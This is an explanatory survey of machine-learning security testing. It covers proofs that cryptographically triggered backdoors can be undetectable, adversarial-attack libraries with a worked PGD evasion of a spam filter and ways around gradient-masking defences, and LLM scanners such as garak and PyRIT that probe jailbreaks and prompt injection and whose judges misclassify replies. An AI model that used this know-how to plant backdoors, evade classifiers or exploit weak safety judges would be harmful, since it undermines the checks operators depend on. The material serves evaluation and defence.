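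### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can find every backdoor. It gave separate proofs for a defender who can only query the model and for one who can inspect it.

The proof about queries covers any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a step that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of the input's numbers. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as before. A defender without the attacker's private key has practically no chance of seeing the model misbehave, even with carefully chosen queries. Trigger reconstruction through queries would also fail, because finding the trigger would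 mean forging a signature. The proof doesn't guarantee that the added step would go unnoticed by someone who examined the model's internals.

The proof about inspection is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers certain methods of learning over random features, in which the model transforms its input with randomly chosen functions and then learns how to combine the results. The attacker chooses those functions from a special distribution that looks random to anyone without a secret key. A defender could have the weights, the architecture and all the training data and still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker needs to change only the source of the random numbers, not the data or the training method. Most modern neural networks, including language models, also train their earlier layers, so this proof doesn't directly cover them.

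Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, meaning that no method works against every possible attacker. Some backdoors may still be easy to find. The attacker in the proofs controls how somebody else's model is built and designs the backdoor around a cryptographic key. An attacker who plants documents on the web controls neither the training procedure nor its random numbers, and has to rely on the model to learn the trigger from examples. In the tests described above, that kind of learning left traces, such as an unusually small trigger or memorised training text. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction.

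The proofs matter most for a company that hires an outside firm to train its model, because a skilled and dishonest firm would have the control needed to plant a backdoor. Choosing the supplier carefully and keeping records of how the model was built may protect the company more than any scan of the finished weights. Reese and colleagues also cite the work as a reason to study repairs that don't depend on finding the backdoor first.

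### What a product claim should include

A vendor that advertises "model scanning" may search only for malware. Microsoft's service for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, scans prominent models for malware, while the company's announcement presents the backdoor scanner as research. The detection rates in the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues apply to the research scanner, not to the Foundry service.

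A buyer should ask which kinds of trigger and behaviour a backdoor detector was tested on, whether the test models resembled those the buyer uses, and how many of the test models were clean. To support a claim that fewer than 1 per cent of clean models cause a false alarm, a vendor would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Even then, as with the pickle scanners, most alarms could be false if backdoors are rare.

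## Adversarial-testing libraries for classifiers

A classifier can be easy to fool even if nobody has tampered with its weights. Adversarial-testing libraries measure this weakness by making small changes to ordinary inputs and counting how often the model then gives a wrong answer. The three best known are Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM.

### What goes in and what comes out

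The user supplies a model, a set of inputs with their correct labels, an attack, and a limit on how much the attack may change each input. The library returns the altered inputs and either reports the model's accuracy under attack or lets the user work it out with a simple calculation. This accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is the share of all inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack.

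The most common measure of a change, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input. Colour values in a picture run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attack raise or lower every value by up to 8, which is usually hard to see. Another measure, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the documentation for a public ranking of defended models, gives an example with 50 pictures from CIFAR-10. The model labelled 46 of them correctly before a basic Foolbox attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 29 afterwards, so its accuracy under attack was 58 per cent. With so few pictures, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

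Foolbox can also search for the smallest change that fools the model, so the user doesn't have to choose a limit. According to *Foolbox* (2017), its attacks adjust their own settings during this search, and the user decides what counts as success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.

ART works with the widest range of models. The libraries it supports include scikit-learn and XGBoost, so a bank could use it to test a fraud detector built from decision trees. ART also includes attacks that poison training data, copy a model or extract information about the data used to train it.

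### Which libraries still get updates

ART is the only one of the three that clearly still gets new releases, and they are infrequent. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* listed version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest. OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* dates the last code change to about December 2025. Version 1.20.0, the previous release, added support for recent YOLO models and dropped two outdated machine-learning frameworks, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*.

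releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10, in every version of ART up to and including 1.20.1, the latest. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for automating pipelines, opens PyTorch files without the weights-only loader, so using it to test a stranger's model could run the stranger's code.

Foolbox's latest release is version 3.3.4, according to Ecosyste.ms in June 2026, and PyUp dates it to March 2024. The library had 13,827 downloads in the month before the June 2026 listing, compared with about 27,700 for ART. These counts include automated downloads, so they don't show how many people use either library.

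CleverHans appears to be dormant. In early 2025 Snyk, a software-security company, rated its maintenance "Inactive" and dated its last release to three years earlier. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no change to the code since April 2024. CleverHans may still run older attacks correctly, but a team starting now would do better with ART, or with Foolbox if it works with the team's version of PyTorch.

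### The projected-gradient attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that other attacks using the same information were unlikely to do much better. PGD relies on the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how fast the model's loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack repeats this step:

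x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. Π is projection, which moves any number past the limit back to the limit.

As an example, suppose a very simple spam filter looks at two features of a message, each between 0 and 1. The first, x₁, measures how much sales language the message contains, and the second, x₂, how closely it resembles the recipient's usual mail. The filter calculates a score

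z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and calls the message spam if z is above 0. A spam message with features (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.4, so the filter catches it. For a spam message the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or 0.51 here, and its gradient is (−0.80, 0.40).

With a limit of 0.15 and a step size of 0.2, one step of PGD works as follows:

1. The signs of the gradient are (−1, +1), so the attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂.
2. A step of 0.2 takes the message to (0.4, 0.5).
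3. Both features have moved too far, so the projection brings them back to (0.45, 0.45).
4. The new score is 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and the filter calls the message ordinary. The loss has risen to 0.72.

One step is enough because this filter is linear, so the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient's direction changes with the input, so the attack needs many smaller steps, often from several random starting points.

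### Attacks without access to the weights

PGD needs the model's weights to calculate a gradient, whereas a black-box attack needs only the model's outputs. If the model gives confidence scores, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct label. If it gives only a label, the attacker can start from an input the model misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the model still misclassifies it. An attacker can also train an imitation model, attack that and send the results to the real one, much as the researchers at Silent Break Security did with Proofpoint's filter. Black-box attacks are usually weaker. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained was 64 per cent accurate against black-box attacks but only 46 per cent accurate against PGD with full access. A company that tests only with black-box attacks will therefore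 tend to overestimate how well its model would do if the weights leaked.

### How a weak model can pass

A model's accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on its accuracy against the strongest attack within the same limit, because another attack may succeed where the first failed. In the example with 50 pictures, two stronger attacks reduced the model's accuracy from 58 to 52 per cent. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* therefore overstates what a benchmark can show when it says that high accuracy "corresponds to a robust model".

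The bound can be very loose if the gradient is useless. Suppose someone multiplies all the numbers in the spam filter's formula by 1,000. The filter still makes the same decisions, but the spam message now scores 400 instead of 0.4. The loss and its gradient are around 10⁻¹⁷⁰ or smaller, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the message stays at (0.6, 0.3) and the test counts it as robust, even though the altered message at (0.45, 0.45) would still get through.

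*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every value in the model's gradients was zero, so PGD worked poorly. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack much more effective.

Defences can spoil gradients in other ways, often unintentionally. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes and a way around each.

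| Why the gradient fails | How an attack can recover it |
|---|---|
| The defence includes an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding | Replace that operation with a similar smooth one, but only when calculating the gradient |
| The defence changes the input or the model at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient vanishes or becomes enormous | Rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't pass through the repeated calculation |

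They also listed warning signs that anyone with one of these libraries can check:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than one with full access.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack fails.
- Raising the limit doesn't make the attack succeed more often.
- Some inputs survive even with no limit at all.

An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a plane with a picture of a dog. If it doesn't, which is the last sign, the attack is broken and its results at smaller limits mean little. A model can show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients.

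### Two rounds of failed defences

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers had claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on attackers being unable to use the model's gradients. The methods defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, within the limits on attacks that the developers had set.

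The other two used forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples of its own training data. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the model's weights, δ is a change to the input, S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over the data. The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change that does the most harm. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. Their CIFAR-10 figure of 46 per cent has survived later testing well: Athalye and colleagues measured 47 per cent, and RobustBench lists 44 per cent under a stronger set of attacks.

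After 2018, far more developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and defeated every one, although nearly all had already been tested this way. They chose the 13 to cover a range of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences, but they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

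The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A library can supply attack components, but someone has to study the defence and decide how to combine them.

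*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Carlini and others have since tried to automate this work with AI agents. Their agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those in real research code. A stronger language model reached 21 per cent on the real code. Those results date from 2025, and agents built on newer models would probably do better.

New defences have continued to fail. Talluri cites work by Kassis and others, also from 2025, on defences that use an image-generating model to clean each picture before classifying it. These defences had appeared robust because earlier tests calculated the gradients wrongly and used too few random draws, two of the faults Athalye and colleagues described seven years before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, guarantees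 and practical robustness.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the perturbation limit, check progress at intervals, and halve the step size if too few recent steps have increased the loss. The third looks for the smallest change that succeeds. The fourth is a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries per input and can reveal weaknesses in a model whose gradients are useless.

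One of the two PGD versions uses a loss that multiplying the model's scores cannot affect:

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The version in AutoAttack also uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four labels. A spam filter with only two labels, "spam" and "ordinary", would need a different loss.

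Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. Croce and colleagues accept that testing defences in general requires adaptive attacks, so they restrict which models can enter. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that an automatic test is mostly accurate for models that meet these conditions. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found beside the AutoAttack result.

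That second figure has proved necessary. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a component that developers can add to a finished model, and reports that it raised the record on CIFAR-10 from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. RobustBench now lists that model at 73.10 per cent, because an attack that replaced the component with a smoother one when calculating gradients lowered its score. The original model is still listed at 73.71 per cent. Each of the two other models with the component on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists also now ranks below the model it was meant to improve. MeanSparse's claimed ImageNet record of 62.12 per cent therefore deserves some caution until someone tries the same attack on that model.

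AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of a 2021 defence that uses a neural differential equation, by about 7 points (71.28 per cent against 64.20). These cases support Tramèr and colleagues' argument that adaptive attacks are needed. But most models near the top of the list have the same or nearly the same figure in both columns, so AutoAttack is a good first test for ordinary adversarially trained models.

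The leading scores in the spring of 2026 were:

| Test | Limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 labels | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |

A standard, undefended CIFAR-10 model labels 94.78 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and none under attack. Adversarial training clearly helps, but even the leading CIFAR-10 model, built by Bartoldson and others in 2024 and trained on 300 million artificial pictures, fails on more than a quarter of the test pictures when an attack alters them in ways people would hardly notice.

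*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that model first. Progress may have slowed, but RobustBench's list may also be out of date. Ecosyste.ms showed in August 2025 that nobody had changed RobustBench's code since March, and the newest CIFAR-10 models on the list are from 2024.

### What adversarial training costs

Robustness papers usually report a defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without giving an undefended model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On average, the defended models were between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, depending on the test.

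Those figures overstate how much accuracy is lost to the defence, since the best undefended models often have better designs. Compared with undefended models of the same design, the average loss was between 4.0 and 14.0 points. This comparison is fairer, although the averages still include some old defences that later attacks broke. For a spam filter handling a million messages a day, even a 4-point loss would mean 40,000 more mistakes daily, in exchange for protection against attacks that might be rare.

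### Certified robustness

Testing with a library can show that an attack succeeds, but proving that no attack within a given limit can succeed on a given input requires certified robustness. For the spam filter, changing each feature by at most ε lowers the score by at most ε × (2 + 1). A message with a score of 0.4 therefore can't get past the filter if each feature changes by less than 0.4 / 3, or about 0.133.

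A program called a verifier works through a neural network layer by layer to the output, calculating how far the values in each layer could move. These ranges widen along the way, so the proof often fails unless the developers trained the model to keep them narrow.

Randomised smoothing suits larger models. It classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins a share p of the copies, no change with an ℓ2 size below

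R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90 per cent, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. In practice the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Each answer also requires running the model many times, and the noise makes the model less accurate.

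RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model with a certified accuracy. The model's developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24 per cent of the test pictures correctly under any attack within the limit, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent. Its accuracy against the strongest possible attack therefore lies between those two numbers. For the top-ranked model, only the upper bound of 73.71 per cent is known.

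This precision comes with a large loss of accuracy. The certified model labels only 44.73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, though it dates from 2020 and later certified models may do better. A certificate can also be wrong if the verifier that produced it has a bug, and Talluri cites work by He and others that found bugs in three established verifiers.

### Real attackers and the size limit

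Limiting the change to each input value, to 8/255 for example, allows a fair comparison of defences, but few attackers have to respect such a limit. The two people who deceived the Chinese tax system replaced the camera's entire feed, and a spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as it still promotes the product. A test that allows only tiny changes to each value would miss both attacks. Language models need different tests because an attacker can send them any text.

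Such a test can also overstate how easily an attacker can evade the classifier. PGD moved the example message to (0.45, 0.45) by changing both features freely, but a spammer has to write an actual message with those features, and using less sales language might reduce sales.

Training a classifier to resist one kind of change may not protect it against another, and can make it less accurate. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model labelled 74.4 per cent correctly, while the three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the kinds of damage in the test collection, which also includes noise and blur, but a company that makes cameras for cars would still want to know how a model performs in fog.

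Talluri describes a broader test in which Dai and others ran nine kinds of attack on 16 models. When they counted only the most damaging attack, accuracy was worse than random guessing. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so this worst case matters more for security than an average over all nine.

It is less clear how much companies rely on these scores. Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and found no field studies of attacks on deployed models and no research on how security staff work or interpret robustness reports. The selection is small, but it includes AutoAttack and RobustBench, and none of the sources can show whether a poor score has ever stopped a company from deploying a model.

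## Automated vulnerability scanners for language models

Vulnerability scanners for language models send a model many hostile prompts, judge whether each reply is a failure, and report how often the model failed. Judging the replies is the least reliable step, and errors there can easily be larger than a real difference between two models.

### How garak runs a scan

NVIDIA and a community of volunteers maintain garak as free software, according to the project's home page, *LLM vulnerability scanner*. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending messages and analysing the responses. A scan works as follows:

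1. The user connects garak to a target, which can be a model on their own computer, a company's online service or any other program that returns text.
2. Probes send prompts to the target. Each probe tests for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts.
3. If the user wants more variety, optional components called buffs reword or re-encode the prompts first.
4. Detectors judge each reply. They are the judges in garak's design.
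5. garak saves every prompt, reply and verdict in a log and produces a summary page with a failure rate for each probe.

Many of the probes try jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules. Others try prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes. Some probes ask for malware or try to make the model repeat its training data. One checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, because an attacker could publish malware under those names.

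*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe, most with one to five probes each. It also points out that users can't open individual failures from the summary page. To see what the model wrote, they have to read the log.

Most prompts are fixed in advance, but some probes generate new ones based on the target's answers. In the 2024 paper, a small language model conversed with the target to try to make it produce abusive text. garak now has a probe for AI agents that uses a language model to look for ways to misuse an agent's tools, with up to five attempts per tool.

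### PyRIT and promptfoo

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted tools of this kind. CyberSecEval mainly tests whether models write insecure or malicious code. The other three overlap more, but they suit different users.

Microsoft's AI Red Team built PyRIT for its own work and had used it in more than 100 operations by the time of the paper *PyRIT* (2024). PyRIT is a kit for specialists who want to build their own tests, whereas garak comes with a ready-made set. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) found PyRIT the most customisable of the four scanners they tried, but also the one that required the most work on prompts. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, one language model talks to the target while another judges each reply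 and decides whether the conversation should continue. Microsoft's team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that PyRIT moved it from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

Promptfoo is a testing tool for developers, who list their prompts, models and pass criteria in a configuration file and can run the tests automatically whenever they change their application. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, started the company in 2024. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders promised that the tool would stay open source. In June OpenAI said it was winding down Evals,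 its own testing product, and recommended promptfoo instead.

NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI each back one of these scanners and also publish language models. Anyone can inspect the scanners' open-source code, which limits the scope for favouritism, but a buyer should still ask who configured and ran a scan when the scanner's owner also made the model.

### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which looks for particular words or symbols in a reply. It takes little compute, always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and makes clear why it flagged something. But Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such rules detect only known signs of failure.

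Brokman and colleagues give several examples of scanners misjudging a model's replies. One of garak's rules counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained a certain name followed by a colon. The model took on the role the attacker wanted but left out the colon, so garak recorded a failed attack. A rule in Giskard, another open-source scanner, treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content.

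A language-model judge reads the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. It can interpret unfamiliar wording, but it can also misapply its instructions. In one case, a model answered a request with both a refusal and harmful instructions. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part but passed the reply because it also contained a refusal. In another case, Giskard's language model invented a requirement that the target should offer users a way to report problems. The target had properly refused to help with hacking, but the judge failed it for not offering this.

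garak's developers have started to measure their own judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they compare the detectors' verdicts with labelled replies and rate each detector by its F1 score, from "excellent" above 0.8 to "critical" at 0.2 or below. An example results file from January 2026 covers 38 detectors, and others have no rating yet. Language models supplied some of the labels, so the labels may contain errors too.

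### What judge errors do to a low failure rate

Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of prompts, and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time each way. It misses 5 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable replies. For 1,000 prompts, the expected results are:

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge reports a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Acceptable replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
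| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The scanner reports a failure rate of 6.8 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of its 68 findings are false. In general,

reported rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

where p is the true failure rate, m is the share of real failures that the judge misses, and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. With this judge, even a perfect model would score 5 per cent. If developers halved the model's true failure rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate would fall only from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent. At high failure rates the bias reverses, and a model that really failed 60 per cent of the time would score 59 per cent.

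As with the pickle scanners, F1 falls when failures are rare. This judge would score 0.95 ("excellent" on garak's scale) on a balanced test set but 0.43 ("moderate") on the replies in the table.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

p = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

This gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 2 per cent. But with 1,000 prompts, chance alone could put the corrected figure anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.7 per cent. The judge's error rates are also estimates. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10 of 200 acceptable replies in a test, its true false-alarm rate could be anything from about 2.4 to 9 per cent, a range much wider than the 2 per cent the scan is meant to measure.

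False alarms matter more when the pass mark is strict. garak's *Evaluators* lists a "zero tolerance" option as well as one based on a threshold. If a single flagged reply meant failure, a perfect model tested on 100 prompts would fail 99.4 per cent of the time with the judge in the example.

Small differences between models' scores can also come from errors by the classifier that judges their output. In the early test of conversations designed to produce abusive text, Derczynski and colleagues reported rates of 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4. A classifier decided what counted as abusive, so readers can't tell which model was safer without knowing its error rates.

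### Four scanners compared in 2024

Brokman and colleagues, a team at Fujitsu, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval on four language models, using about 5,000 prompts. They also labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. These are the failure rates that the scanners reported for jailbreaks:

| Scanner | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
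| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Failure rates varied widely between scanners. GPT-4o failed 55 per cent of garak's tests but 8 per cent of Giskard's. The rankings of the models were somewhat more consistent. Command R did worst on three of the four scanners, and Llama 3 did best on three. CyberSecEval's results hardly separate the models, because the best and worst were about 6 percentage points apart and the error margins were between 10 and 15 points.

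Each scanner used its own prompts and its own judge, so the table can't show whether the prompts or the judges caused the disagreement. Brokman and colleagues attribute garak's high rates to better attacks, which may be right, but garak's judges also made some of the largest errors. In one category, garak's reported failure rate was 23 per cent with an error margin of 26 points, and the researchers put the error rate in detecting successful attacks as high as 37 per cent.

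The researchers found the language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard more reliable than keyword rules. The size of PyRIT's advantage is uncertain because some of its error margins are implausibly small. One margin is 0.01 per cent, but a single mistake among the 120 hand-labelled replies for that type of attack would be 0.8 per cent. The researchers also left out replies that were hard to classify, so all four scanners would probably make more mistakes in ordinary use.

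All four tools have changed a great deal since the test, and the models it used are old. The test did not include promptfoo. There appears to be no newer test that runs several scanners side by side and checks their verdicts by hand.

### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later Fujitsu study, ran 25 of garak's attack categories on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. It then compared the verdicts of garak's default judges, mostly keyword rules, with those of a language model, Grok-4.1, on the same prompts and replies.

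The two judges disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. In one category, which tests whether a model will go along with false claims, they disagreed 97 per cent of the time. Two judges guessing at random would disagree about half the time, so 97 per cent suggests that they used nearly opposite definitions of failure, or that somebody mistook one judge's passes for failures and its failures for passes.

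To decide which judge was right, the researchers had a third language model, GPT-5.2, assess the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. garak's default judges agreed with it 72 per cent of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89 per cent of the time. The difference varied by category:

| Category | Default judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
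| A family of role-play jailbreaks | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Hidden instructions in encoded text | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Repeating training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Keyword rules did better than language models in four of the 22 categories, so the best approach was to replace only some of the rules. Replacing 17 raised overall accuracy to 89.9 per cent, slightly above the 89.3 per cent from replacing them all. Replacing only the few worst rules brought accuracy to 81.9 per cent and added 15 cents to the scan's cost of roughly $15. Replacing a somewhat larger group brought it to 88.6 per cent and added $1.66. A majority vote among three language models did no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

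These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2. The first author checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 93 per cent. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as successful. One person's labels are weak support for the whole comparison, and two language models may make the same mistakes. Still, an error of a few percentage points in GPT-5.2's verdicts could not explain the result for malware requests.

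Even the better judge is too inaccurate to measure rare failures. If it misclassified 11 per cent of failures and 11 per cent of passes, a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would appear to fail about 13 per cent of the time. If both error rates were 28 per cent, as the default judges' average might suggest, the measured failure rate would be 29 per cent. Erez and colleagues conclude that reported failure rates can vary by up to 33 per cent in either direction depending on the judge.

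Researchers nevertheless use garak's results to compare models. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested six models with 35 probes and relied on garak to decide which attacks had worked. The probes included the role-play jailbreaks for which the default judge was right only about two-thirds of the time in the Fujitsu study. The paper sampled each probe three times to allow for variation in the models' replies, but repeated sampling doesn't correct a rule that misclassifies those replies.

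### What a clean report supports

If a model passes all of n independent tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a scanner finds no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, and it applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test.

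The limit assumes independent trials, but scanner prompts often aren't independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it 100 prompts three times each amounts to only 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If all 300 prompts were slight variations on a few templates, the real limit could be much higher.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent. A judge that wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable replies would give a clean report on 300 prompts only about once in five million scans. A clean report from such a judge would therefore suggest that something had gone wrong.

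A scan may find few successful attacks because the judge never assessed the replies. According to a bug report in PyRIT's public code repository, cited in *Agentic Security* (2026), PyRIT's judges counted replies they could not score, including errors and blocked answers, as failed attacks. A broken connection could then make a model look safe. A report should therefore give the scanning coverage, meaning the share of prompts that produced a reply the judge could assess.

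A failure rate below 1 per cent can still be too high, because a service that receives a million similar prompts could fail up to 10,000 times. An attacker can also repeat a prompt until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. Standard tests usually report only the success rate of a single attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes a Microsoft method for estimating the risk from repeated attempts using a small number of measurements. Even a clean report on a fixed set of prompts gives no assurance against an attacker who adapts to the model's defences.

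### Scores and compliance labels

garak's developers are unusually blunt about their results. The garak user guide asks whether they have scientific validity and answers "No", because scores from different probes are not on a common scale. Derczynski and colleagues call it pointless to treat the results as a benchmark, since every user can configure the scan differently.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how garak can calculate the single score that customers often want. garak grades each probe's result from 1 to 5 in two ways, by the share of prompts the model passed and by comparison with a group of other recent models, and keeps the lower grade. garak's *Calibration* explains that a model can compare well simply because the others also did badly. garak then takes the harmonic mean of the grades for the most important probes, does the same for the next tier, and combines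 the two means, giving the first twice the weight of the second.

For example, if the top-tier grades are 5, 5, 5 and 1, their harmonic mean is 2.5, compared with an ordinary average of 4. If the second tier averages 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3, or 3.0. The developers intended the harmonic mean to make one bad result count heavily. But a model with a grade of 3 on every probe would also score 3.0, and only the full report would show that the first model had a serious weakness. The documentation warns that relying on the score instead of the report is "a security risk" and that scores from different versions of garak are not comparable, so a vendor that advertises a score should give the version and configuration.

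Compliance labels raise a similar problem. garak can group its results under OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, based on tags that developers attach to each probe. A 60 per cent pass rate on one probe looks alarming in a category of its own, but averaging it with nine perfect results would give 96 per cent. The tags can also go out of date. The documentation for garak's agent probe links to excessive agency, number 6 on OWASP's 2025 list, but the probe is tagged with numbers 1, 7 and 8. These tags probably follow an earlier edition.

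OpenAI promotes promptfoo partly as a way for companies to keep records for oversight and accountability. Scanners are well suited to this; garak's log, for example, lets an auditor see every prompt, reply and verdict. But a record that somebody tested for a risk is much weaker evidence than a failure rate measured by a judge whose error rate is known. Webster and D'Angelo also say that more than 350,000 developers have used promptfoo, but that doesn't show how accurate its verdicts are.

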